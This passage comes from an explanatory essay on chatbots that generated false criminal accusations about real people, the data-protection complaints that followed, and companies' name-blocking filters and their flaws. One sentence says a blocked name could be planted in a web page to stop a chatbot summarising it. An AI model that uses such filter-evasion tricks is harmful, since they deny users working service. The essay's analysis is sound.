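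In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. In noyb's view, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. European data protection authorities had said in a 2024 report on ChatGPT that such notices were helpful but insufficient.

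A sentence that gives a man's real name and home town and falsely calls him a murderer is inaccurate personal data, however the system produced it. OpenAI could argue that a language model isn't a database of people, since it contains no entry that reads "Holmen, murderer" and generated the false sentence only when someone asked a question. This is a reasonable description of how models work, and it explains why a correction is technically difficult, but it is a poor defence of the output.

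Deciding what the authority could order is harder. ChatGPT has stopped producing the false story, but its web search may only be masking the cause. Engineers cannot simply delete a faulty fact from billions of parameters, and no one has shown that there was one. An authority could require a result, such as no false accusations in a thousand varied questions about Holmen, and leave the method to OpenAI. Outsiders could check this much more easily.

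Bernklau's experience shows how little a private person may achieve. He filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue it because no person had made the false statements, according to The Decoder. Bavaria's data protection authority then took up the matter with Microsoft, which led to the deletion that lasted about three days. The prosecutors' reason is understandable in criminal law, which punishes people for what they do knowingly. But if every area of law adopted it, a company could avoid responsibility for any statement by having a machine produce it.

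### Blocking a name

If a chatbot keeps repeating a false claim about someone, the company can stop it from answering questions about that person. The Decoder reported that Microsoft eventually seemed to have done this with Bernklau's name in Copilot. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when its answer would have included certain names. The names included Brian Hood, the mayor it had falsely described as guilty of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely accused of harassment.

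Such a block is probably a simple filter outside the model that compares the text with a list of names and stops the answer if it finds a match. The false association remains in the model, but the user never sees it. The filter is quick to add and far more dependable than retraining, and someone who has been falsely called a child abuser may well prefer no answer to another attempt to correct the model.

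Blocking a person's name still harms that person. A block hides Bernklau's articles along with the crimes falsely attributed to him. Hood exposed a bribery scandal, and a chatbot that can't print his name can't credit him for it. As more people use chatbots to find experts, businesses or job candidates, those missing from the answers could lose work. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in another case, when a complainant represented by noyb asked it to correct a false date of birth. It replied that it could block information about him but could not correct the date alone.

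Blocking a name also affects other people who share it, without their consent. One of the names that stopped ChatGPT was David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and the company restored it. A filter that matches only spelling applies to everyone with the same name, so if 200 people share a name, protecting one of them also blocks the other 199. The filter can also fail to protect the right person. Blocking "Jeffery Battle" would not block "Jeffrey Battle", a spelling that users could easily type by mistake.

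The filter can also interfere with unrelated work. A teacher who asks for help with a class list may get no answer because one pupil has a blocked name. Someone could insert a blocked name into a web page to stop a chatbot from summarising it.

A narrower filter would block only a name that appears together with an accusation. It could let a chatbot describe Bernklau's articles but withhold any claim that he had committed a crime, unless a reliable source about the same man supported it. This is harder than matching a name, because the system has to recognise accusations in many wordings and distinguish a reporter from a defendant. The model already failed at that same task, but wrongly withholding one answer from a user does less harm than a false accusation, which can ruin someone's reputation.
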